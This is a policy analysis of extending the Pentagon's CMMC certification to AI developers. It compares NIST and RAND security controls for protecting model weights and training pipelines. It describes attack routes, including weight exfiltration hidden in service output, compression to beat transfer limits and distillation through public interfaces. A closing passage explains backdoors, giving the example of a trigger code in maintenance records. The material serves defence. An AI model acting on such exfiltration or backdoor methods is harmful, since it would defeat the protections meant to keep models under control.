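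| Catalogue | What it covers | Specific to AI? | Could an assessor test it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 Revision 3 | CUI on contractors' systems | No | Yes, with NIST's procedures | Final since 2024, but CMMC still uses Revision 2 |
| SP 800-172 Revision 3 | CUI in critical programmes | No | Yes, with NIST's procedures | Final since May 2026, but CMMC still uses the 2021 edition |
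| NIST's control overlays for AI | AI systems, by type of use | Yes | Partly | Outline of the first overlay |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Cybersecurity goals for organisations that use AI or face attacks that use it | Yes | Not directly | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| The Pentagon's AI tailoring guide | AI systems run by or for the Pentagon | Yes | Partly | Version 2, from July 2025 |
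| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Yes | Yes, but mainly the management process | In use since 2023 |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | AI services and their suppliers | Yes | Largely | In use since 2025 |

Narrower sources, such as RAND's security levels for model weights and joint government guidance on AI data, could fill particular gaps.

### The next editions of CMMC's own standards

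SP 800-171 Revision 3 has 97 requirements in 17 families, compared with 110 in 14 under Revision 2, because NIST dropped some requirements and merged others. NIST also aligned the text more closely with SP 800-53 and introduced "organization-defined parameters". These are blanks for an agency or company to fill in, such as how many days an account can go unused before the company must disable it. The Pentagon set values for all 88 parameters in April 2025, according to *NIST 800-171 Rev.3 Draft*, a guide by the vendor SSE.

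The new families cover planning, the acquisition of systems and services, and supply-chain risk. The supply-chain family requires a company to keep a plan for managing these risks, use purchasing methods that reduce them, and have a process for finding and fixing weaknesses among its suppliers. The last requirement includes a blank for the security requirements that the company must enforce. The Pentagon could use the blank to make AI contractors record where each dataset and pretrained model came from, without adding a new requirement to the standard. It would have to state that datasets count as part of the supply chain, since an assessor might otherwise look only at hardware and software.

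Contractors can't use Revision 3 for CMMC yet because a 2024 class deviation, a formal departure from the procurement rules, keeps them on Revision 2 (GovWin, *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*). In July 2026, the Pentagon's regulatory agenda listed an interim final rule to move CMMC to Revision 3 and incorporate the parameters. The target date was that month, but the rule hadn't appeared by early September, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

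Civilian agencies may require Revision 3 before the Pentagon does. In June, the council that writes the FAR proposed a rule on CUI for nearly all federal contractors, based on Revision 3 with the Pentagon's values. It intends to finish the rule by the end of 2026, with no phase-in period. Secureframe points out that a company with both civilian and defence contracts might then have to meet Revisions 2 and 3 at once. An AI framework that cited only Revision 2 would soon need updating.

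SP 800-172, the source of CMMC's Level 3 requirements, also has a new edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), which replaced the February 2021 version. NIST lists expanded requirements for access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains, and released matching assessment procedures the same day. The new segmentation requirements could help a company isolate a training cluster from its office network.

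NIST expects agencies to select requirements from SP 800-172 based on their missions and risks, rather than adopt all of them. The Pentagon selected 24 for Level 3. It could select a different set for AI developers, and assessors would already have procedures for testing those requirements. However, the requirements in the new edition are still designed to protect CUI, so the Pentagon would have to extend them to commercial weights. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, advises companies to plan for the new edition before CMMC adopts it.

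### Catalogues written for AI

NIST's control overlays come closest to what the framework needs. They start from SP 800-53, which Section 1513 names as part of the 800 series, and adapt its controls to AI. The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
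- security controls for AI developers.

According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project changed its name in October 2026 because an executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name, so searches may turn up both.

NIST (2026) published an outline of the predictive AI overlay for a workshop in January. It planned to release full drafts of both that overlay and a general introduction by the end of June, and to finish all five volumes in 2027 if it had the resources. On 2 December, the project page still listed the January outline as the newest document. The volume for AI developers, which matters most for Section 1513, is fourth in the planned order.

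The Pentagon could help NIST write the developer volume sooner. Section 1513 requires the Secretary to seek to collaborate with industry and academia through a new or existing public-private partnership. NIST already runs workshops and an online discussion group for its overlays, so the Pentagon wouldn't need to assemble the same experts again.

A bigger difficulty is that the overlays assume an organisation already has SP 800-53's moderate baseline in place. A Level 2 contractor may lack parts of it. For example, the outline includes a control for detecting denial-of-service attacks on a model. It assumes the underlying system already has denial-of-service protection, which Level 2 doesn't specifically require. If the Pentagon copied the AI controls into CMMC, it would also have to add the general controls they depend on. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may change it.

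NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less useful as a source of requirements. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is organised by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. These outcomes describe what an organisation should achieve, and someone would have to turn them into specific measures before an assessor could pass or fail a company on them. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, but only the first is central to Section 1513. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

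### The Pentagon's guide and MITRE ATLAS

DoD (2025) wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* for AI systems run by the Pentagon or by a contractor on its behalf. CMMC excludes these systems, but the guide is a promising source of requirements for contractors because it takes its controls from the federal rules for national security systems, which Section 1513 uses as its benchmark for the most capable AI.

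The guide treats the model and the infrastructure that runs it separately. The infrastructure needs formal authorisation. The model doesn't, but its developers must provide evidence of its security, including:

- who supplied it and how they trained it;
- the results of security scans and tests;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software;
- records of changes.

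An assessor could already ask a contractor for most of this. The controls themselves are harder to use, because each Pentagon organisation decides which ones are appropriate and feasible. Some are also very abstract. For AI models in development, the guide recommends all 33 of SP 800-53's additions to its control on engineering principles, including "reduced complexity" and "economic security". It isn't clear how an assessor would test whether the complexity of a file of weights had been reduced enough.

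The guide relies heavily on ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiles it from observed attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. One technique in ATLAS is exfiltration through an inference interface, in which an attacker extracts private information by querying a model. ATLAS describes how such an attack works and suggests general defences, but it doesn't set requirements that a company can meet or fail. A framework designer can use it to look for attacks that a proposed set of controls would miss.

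The guide lists 23 threats to deployed AI systems alongside a single paragraph of general defences, then gives a long, separate table of controls. A contractor can't tell from this which control is supposed to stop which attack. NIST's outline is better in this respect because it links each of its worked examples to numbered attacks in NIST's own taxonomy.

In September 2025, the Pentagon also announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, the process that the guide supports. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) reported that the Pentagon criticised the old framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The Pentagon's chief information officer (DoW CIO) still listed the guide in an online library in July 2026. The guide's controls and evidence list remain useful, but the procedures around them may not last.

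### The two private-sector catalogues

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* describes it as the certifiable complement to NIST's voluntary framework. An auditor checks whether the company assesses its AI risks, assigns responsibility, selects suitable controls and reviews the results. The company can exclude controls if it justifies the decision. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the company manages AI risk, but weak evidence that it could stop a spy from copying its model weights.

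The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers more technical detail. Its AI Controls Matrix had 243 control objectives in 18 domains when it came out in July 2025, and includes guidance for auditors. It also divides responsibility among cloud providers, model developers, application developers and customers. That division would help the Pentagon, since Section 1513 calls for requirements that match what each company does. The Pentagon would still have to choose the objectives that matter for defence, because the matrix also covers broader AI governance.

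### One control through an overlay

SP 800-53's control RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, shows what an overlay adds. The AI-specific text in the table comes from NIST's outline. The outline doesn't specify any evidence, so the table lists what an assessor could reasonably request.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Original control | Scan the system and its applications for vulnerabilities at a frequency the organisation sets, and when new vulnerabilities that may affect the system come to light. Analyse the results and fix real problems within a set time. |
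| AI-specific value for the scanning frequency | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. |
| AI-specific guidance | Consider machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, shifting computing resources and model files. |
| Evidence | An inventory of those components, the pipeline's change log, dated scan reports, repair records and a demonstration of the scanner. |

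CMMC requirement 3.11.2 already calls for periodic scans, which cover software on any in-scope machine. The overlay mainly adds the scan after a model or pipeline change and the explicit list of AI components.

Suppose a contractor retrains a model every month to predict failures in aircraft parts. An assessor could ask for the scan that followed each of the year's 12 retraining runs in the change log. If the contractor has only nine scans, it may argue that the other three changes weren't significant. NIST doesn't define "significant" in the outline, and it warns in its guidance on another control that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. The Pentagon could avoid this dispute by requiring a scan before each new version of a model goes into service.

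The regular scanning interval has a similar problem. NIST only partly fills the blank in the original control, because the organisation still sets the interval. The Pentagon would need to specify a maximum if it wanted assessors to treat companies consistently.

Scanners mainly look for known flaws in software, so even a perfect record of scans would not rule out harmful behaviour that an attacker had trained into the model.

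RA-5 is the most concrete of the 11 worked examples in NIST's outline. The other ten add only guidance, and none of the 11 changes the wording of a control. For least privilege (AC-6), NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines and for the services that run models, each with access only to particular datasets and files. An assessor could easily test that by listing the accounts and their permissions. But NIST asks organisations only to "consider" it, and says they can use as many or as few of the suggestions in its overlays as they like. Before CMMC could use the overlays, the Pentagon would have to turn many of the suggestions into requirements, split each requirement into assessment objectives, and decide how many points it was worth.

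### Every level, a separate module or another certificate

The Pentagon could add its AI requirements to every CMMC level. This would be the simplest option to explain, because a company's level would still show everything it had to meet. It would also cover AI that a contracting officer had overlooked. But most CMMC companies don't build or host AI for the Pentagon. A machine shop could mark the new requirements as not applicable, but it would still have to read them, check whether its software included AI and record its reasoning. The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 largely because of the burden on small companies, so it is unlikely to want to give them all this extra work.

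Section 1513's preference for strict requirements that suit all software supports a more limited version. Some measures that AI needs would also protect other software. For example, checking that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it works for a missile's navigation code as well as for a model. The Pentagon could put measures like this in CMMC's general requirements, probably at Level 3, and keep AI-specific ones, such as scans after retraining, separate.

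A separate AI module would apply only when a contract involved covered AI. It could have separate parts for training, storing and hosting models, which would fit the law's requirement for narrow tailoring much better than a uniform level. It would also make the cost-benefit analysis easier, since the Pentagon could estimate the effect of each part separately. Programme managers may already have some room to try this. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) notes that they can still require additional protections during the suspension where law and regulation allow. But if each manager required different protections, contractors would face the same inconsistency they already complain about with CUI.

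The module would need to build on a set of general security requirements. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from a compliance firm, predicts that new AI requirements will be added to Level 2 for contractors whose AI touches CUI. That wouldn't work for a commercial developer whose training systems fall outside CMMC, because those systems don't already have to meet Level 2. The Pentagon could apply the Level 2 requirements to any system that holds covered AI, whether or not it holds CUI, and then add the module. Otherwise, a developer might scan its models carefully but not require multi-factor login for its administrators.

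Elevate also lists four types of control that it says the framework points to, including input validation and output monitoring. These are sensible measures, but Section 1513 contains no such list, so a contractor that buys products to match Elevate's list is guessing at what the Pentagon will require.

The Pentagon could instead accept another certificate as equivalent, which would spare companies a second audit of the same work. Reusing assessments is one of the Department of War's principles for its new approach to cyber risk. The Pentagon already accepts clouds with FedRAMP-equivalent security, and the CMMC rule lets a company convert a perfect score on an earlier government assessment into Level 2 certification. But that assessment tested the same 110 requirements as Level 2. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit tests something quite different from protection against a foreign intelligence service,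 and the certificate may cover only one of a company's products.

The Pentagon's AI guide suggests a safer way to reuse assessments. Before accepting earlier work on an AI system, officials review the evidence behind it and check whether it meets the needs of the new use. For contractors, the Pentagon could publish a table showing which module requirements each outside certificate satisfies. A company with an ISO certificate might get credit for its risk assessment and staff responsibilities, but would still have to show an assessor how it protected its model weights.

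A module with credit for outside evidence looks like the best of these options, provided general software measures go into CMMC itself. It would also suit the wider reform. SC Media reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. A module could require new evidence whenever a model changed, not just at the assessment every three years.

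The details of that reform are still unsettled. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Third-party certification remained on hold in November. The Pentagon could reduce the risk of having to rewrite the module by basing it on SP 800-53 controls instead of the numbering in SP 800-171 Revision 2, because NIST's AI overlays and both revisions of SP 800-171 derive from SP 800-53.

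## Protecting model weights from theft

CMMC Level 2 focuses on confidentiality, which suits model weights because the main concern with them is theft. But its requirements fit documents and databases that many employees need to read, and weights are easier to steal than these in some ways and easier to guard in others. An extended CMMC would therefore need new controls against theft, even though theft is the threat it already covers best.

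### How weights differ from documents

A model's weights come in one file, or a small set of files, that holds most of what the developer paid for, whereas a thief who copies a few of a company's documents usually gets only a small part of their total value. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

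Accelerators have to decrypt weights to use them, so a model in constant use is constantly exposed, unlike an archived drawing that a company can leave encrypted for years. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, treats serving a model as a high-risk phase because companies run the same unchanged weights in many places, on rented accelerators and in shared data centres. Staff also often work with the weights directly, and RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools give their users full access to them.

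Theft is also permanent. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't recall a stolen model or stop the thief from running it without safeguards. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Two features of model weights help the defender. The largest models take up a terabyte or more, so copying one takes time and creates traffic that someone may notice. And most people who use a model never need to read its weights, because they can simply send it questions. By contrast, an engineer can memorise a model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with that problem separately and relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which means telling each employee only what their work requires. Section 1513 covers methods and algorithms as well as weights, so the Pentagon will need both kinds of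 protection.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees and staging armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method. According to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

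RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker. It generally put a defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it protects against. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, an outside penetration test |
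| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, two-person approval, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, facilities fit for top-secret material, eight independent layers of defence |

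The levels rest on expert judgement, not on records of how often companies at each level lose their weights. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable and that its lists of security measures were not a compliance regime. The Pentagon could use the levels to decide which attackers it wants to stop, but it would need more precise requirements that an assessor could test.

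### Standards and commitments since 2024

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching SL3, adapted from SP 800-53. They address 31 attack methods and are designed so that a company can introduce them within six to 12 months. NIST's AI overlays also adapt SP 800-53, so both sets of controls would fit in one AI module.

In March, the non-profit SL5 Task Force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the top level of the scale. The draft also adapts SP 800-53. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but according to the draft this doesn't imply endorsement.

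Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie safety measures, including security, to a model's capabilities. RAND found in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. By 2025, OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems disconnected from the internet, controlled some rooms with fingerprint scanners and blocked internet connections by default to protect its weights, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

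Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have passed SL3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from early December that security assessments put both at or slightly below that level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify them. Anthropic also acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level needed. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

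### How CMMC compares with RAND's levels

RAND lists the measures in SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 among the many needed for SL3. SL4 includes the FedRAMP High cloud controls, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified information. RAND doesn't compare CMMC's individual requirements with these security levels, so the table below is inferred from the two sets of rules and has no official standing.

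| Subject | CMMC Level 1 | CMMC Level 2 | Added at CMMC Level 3 | RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Verified identity | Multi-factor login | Systems authenticate each other | Multi-factor at SL1, hardware keys at SL2 |
| People with access | Authorised users only | Least privilege | Company-controlled equipment only | Numerical limits at SL3 |
| Copies | Wiping of old media | Control of media and of where CUI goes | Secure transfers between security domains | A few central copies at SL3 |
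| Encryption | None | FIPS-validated products where encryption protects CUI | None | Encrypted storage at SL1, managed keys at SL2, confidential computing at SL4 |
| Two-person approval | None | Separation of duties | None | Sensitive code and full copies at SL3 |
| Insiders | None | Screening and awareness training | Action when adverse information emerges | Screening every six months at SL3 for people with access |
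| Simulated attacks | None | None | At least yearly | Outside test at SL2, continuous testing at SL3 |
| Patching | Timely | Within the company's own deadline | None | Critical patches on production systems within 7 days at SL3 |
| Buildings | Locks, escorts, entry logs | Monitoring of the site | None | Two locked or staffed checkpoints at SL3, armed guards at SL5 |
| Outgoing data | Control of the network boundary | Traffic blocked by default | Secure transfers between security domains | Volume limits on some interfaces at SL3, on all connections at SL4 |

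On this comparison, CMMC Level 1 falls short even of SL1. Level 2 covers most of SL1 but not all of SL2, since a company could pass while keeping weights on laptops and without hiring anyone to test its systems by attacking them. Level 3 exceeds SL2 in places, such as by requiring a round-the-clock security operations centre, but lacks several of SL3's most effective measures against copying weights. A CMMC Level 3 certificate would therefore be poor evidence that a developer had reached SL3.

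RAND's levels also fit small contractors badly. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A 60-person manufacturer that had fine-tuned a model on its drawings would have to assign 40 per cent of its staff to security. For a company like that, the Pentagon could choose the SL3 measures that suit the model and let an outside provider do the monitoring.

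### Copies, keys and people

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is probably the cheapest improvement. At SL2, a company may have untracked copies around its internal network as long as each is protected. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make more copies. An assessor could test this by comparing an inventory of approved copies with a search of the company's storage.

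RAND also suggests that no more than 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work directly with them on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of RAND's experts said weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The Pentagon could instead require each developer to propose a limit for its contract and justify any increase.

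Encryption protects weights only if the key is safe. On an ordinary server, an attacker who controls the operating system can often read the key or wait until the accelerator has decrypted the file. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by making the processor or accelerator enforce the protection. In the arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues describe:

1. The accelerator keeps its keys in a part of the chip that the rest of the server can't read.
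2. It proves its identity and shows which firmware it is running before anyone sends it the encrypted weights.
3. It cuts off the server's access to its memory, decrypts the weights and runs only approved, signed code.
4. It encrypts the results before it restores the server's access.

Current accelerators don't fully achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. Existing products also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights. The Pentagon could require companies to turn on whatever protection their chips have, but it couldn't require the full arrangement until new hardware is available.

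Two-person approval protects against both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that an intruder with two stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. CMMC's nearest requirement is separation of duties (3.1.4). The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 includes dual authorisation, which the Pentagon didn't choose for Level 3 but could now add for AI developers.

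Vetting is harder to write into a contract. At SL3, a company checks every employee's background and screens people with access to weights every six months. RAND cites a Pentagon finding that colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking information. Reporting programmes could therefore plausibly catch some thefts early. But RAND warns that a foreign agent can pose as someone whose cause an employee supports, so even a loyal employee may unknowingly help the agent. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, with interviews of references for the top two, but still doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states.

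Physical security matters because an attacker with access to the machines can bypass many of the software controls. At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the servers must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and guards regularly search for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 bans phones and other digital devices near the weights. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, that includes an anonymous, second-hand account of attackers stealing intellectual property from a large US company's AI data centre. The study's warning that companies may be unable to retrofit dozens of sites is more useful to the Pentagon, because it means that a late decision on physical requirements could be very expensive.

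### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a connection gives the time needed to copy it:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 93 days. An attacker may not need the full file, since RAND notes that models still work reasonably well at 4 bits per parameter. Storing the weights that way would halve the transfer time.

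| Outgoing data | 8-bit copy (1 terabyte) | 4-bit copy (half a terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month, RAND's total for an isolated SL5 network | 20 months | 10 months |
| 5 per cent of the full file a year, RAND's suggestion for SL4 | 20 years | 10 years |

These times are upper limits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that an attacker can compress weights before sending them, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its full size. On that assumption, the SL4 limit delays a thief by about two years instead of 20.

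For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's fixed SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is 12 times the SL4 limit, as the table shows. SL5 includes the SL4 measures, so the stricter limit still applies to network connections, but a regulator that copied only the monthly figure would get a weaker rule than it expected. RAND's SL3 example has a similar problem, because it suggests that up to 50 researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, or 600 gigabytes a year in total. A contract rule should limit the total as a share of the model's size.

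A public service can't simply adopt such a limit because its normal output is too large. Suppose 100,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token. The service sends out 20 megabytes per second, so a connection just large enough for its customers could carry the whole terabyte in about 14 hours. An attacker who replaced all the answers with pieces of the weights would soon be noticed, but hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about 58 days and might go undetected.

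The SL4 limit would prevent this, but it would shut down the service, because five per cent of a terabyte a year is about 1,600 bytes per second, enough for only eight users at that speed. The developer could divide the service among many separate systems, each with its own limit, but an attacker who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights, so a developer could compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. It also suggests having the most capable model only answer very short questions from a weaker model, which writes the text that users see. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a separate system check whether the approved model could plausibly have produced each answer, which makes it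 harder to hide weights in the choice of words.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be very effective and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously harm normal use. The arithmetic suggests that both could be right about different systems. A strict limit is realistic for storage and for much research, where little data needs to leave, but a large public service needs monitoring and protected hardware instead. The Pentagon could write a separate rule for each kind of system.

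### What "similar to national security systems" would add

For the most capable models, Section 1513 calls for protection similar to that of national security systems. A natural starting point is Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for commercial clouds that hold information classified as Secret. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of controls for frontier AI, describes it as combining FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (the federal control set for national security systems), and further additions for classified and Pentagon data.

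Thiergart and colleagues also plan to build on Impact Level 6, and their draft shows what the strictest version might add to CMMC:

- **Rooms:** The weights and every system with a network path to them sit inside windowless enclosures built to the standard for intelligence facilities. Shielding keeps equipment from leaking information through radio signals or power lines.
- **Entry:** People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.
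- **Networks:** The network has no outside connections. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.
- **Software:** Only tested and signed code can run next to the weights, and researchers can't write or change code there interactively.

The Pentagon can help firms with some of this in ways they can't manage alone. Government contractors can use NSA-certified encryption equipment, which meets a higher standard than the commercial devices in the draft. Classified contracts may also allow the government to vet key staff. A supplier covered by Section 1513 could therefore reach this level more easily than a developer with no Pentagon agreement.

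But a network with no outside connections can't serve the public. The draft is meant mainly for developers whose models are close to automating AI research, for whom internal use may be worth more than sales. For models on public services, RAND suggests sealed hardware that could run or fine-tune a model but never release its weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024. Training across several data centres would also be difficult, because the draft requires each group of machines with access to the weights to stay in one building. Encrypted disks would have to carry larger transfers between buildings.

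The Pentagon probably can't require the full SL5 design for every copy of a commercial model without forcing the developer to choose between its customers and the contract. It could start by requiring something close to Impact Level 6 for training systems and stored copies, and require SL4 measures on public services where the hardware allows them. Protection would still be uneven, and a thief would target whichever systems were less secure.

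### Distillation through the public interface

A rival can copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Companies often legitimately distill their own models. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of improperly distilling OpenAI's models, and Babel reports that OpenAI then added measures against distillation.

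The dispute over distillation has grown this year. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that large Western developers have agreed to work together against the practice, and that China rejects the accusations and threatens countermeasures if the US uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Some observers suspect that distillation helped produce Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, but that is speculation. The article also cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Foreign buyers have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The developer can't detect this from its own traffic because the users behaved normally.

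Distillation would not count as a breach under CMMC. Someone with a valid account sends permitted requests and receives answers that contain no CUI. The weights never leave the server, and the logs show a paying customer. The nearest Level 2 requirement, 3.14.7, is to identify unauthorised use of a system, and a developer could argue that its terms of service make distillation unauthorised. But an assessor could not use the requirement to tell distillation from heavy ordinary use. Most commercial services also fall outside both CMMC and the 72-hour reporting duty.

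Limits on outgoing data do little to stop a rival from collecting a model's answers. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to about 2 gigabytes, or 0.2 per cent of a 1-terabyte model. Even under the SL4 limit, a rival could collect 25 million such answers in a year.

RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use a model and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many accounts, since a rival can spread its requests among fake accounts. An AI module could require both and define large-scale distillation as a reportable incident. The June presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon a reason to add these requirements. According to a security vendor's article, *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* (Bluhm, 2026), the memorandum directs officials to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation. Requiring companies to detect and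 report distillation is more realistic than requiring them to prevent it altogether, which would mean withholding useful answers from customers.

### Whether strict security slows research too much

Strict security slows research. Researchers lose direct access to weights, wait for approvals and can't try out new code on the systems that hold the weights. Companies rarely say how much time this takes, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report. The figure comes from the company and doesn't show how much safer the weights became.

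Better design can reduce the burden that these protections place on researchers. RAND suggests that researchers could fine-tune a model without reading the weights, through two narrow interfaces, one that returns the model's results and one that returns the signals needed for training. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting researchers test unreviewed code freely in confined areas away from the weights. Both approaches work less well for research that examines the weights themselves, such as some attempts to understand how a model reaches its answers.

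A developer can also prepare early and accept the tightest restrictions later. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to build suitable facilities now, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months if they decide they need it. Until they switch, companies avoid some of the daily burden, but they still pay for the buildings and equipment.

Opponents of regulation argue that developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their models. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, replies that secure facilities take years to build while models improve within months, and that developers still behave like ordinary technology companies. Anthropic's admission that its security is insufficient supports Arnold on this point. A developer also doesn't bear all the harm from a theft, much of which may fall on national security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national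 security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The Pentagon could weigh the delay, as Section 1513 requires, with a simple calculation. Suppose security measures delay a US developer by six weeks, and a theft would save a foreign rival 26 weeks of work. If a week lost by the developer matters as much as a week gained by the rival, the measures are worthwhile when they reduce the chance of theft by more than 6 ÷ 26, or about 23 percentage points. If the developer could cut the delay to two weeks, a reduction of about 8 points would be enough. The calculation leaves out any harm the thief could do with the model, which would justify longer delays for the most dangerous models. It also leaves out theft by other routes, such as distillation, which would reduce the benefit of guarding the weights.

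## Protecting training data and pipelines from tampering

Unlike stealing a copy of a model's weights, tampering with its training pipeline changes the model that the Pentagon will use. The most worrying result is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, and then do what the attacker wants. A model that inspects maintenance records might, for example, approve any part whose record contains a particular code. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers wouldn't know the code.

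### Where an attacker could change a model

A developer typically collects text from the web and buys labels (people's judgements of the right answer for each example). It often starts from a base model that someone else trained, which it loads with open-source packages. It then runs scripts that turn the data into weights, and saves checkpoints during training. An attacker could interfere at any of these points. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect confidentiality, so the matches in the table are approximate.

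| Point of attack | What an attacker could do | Nearest requirement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
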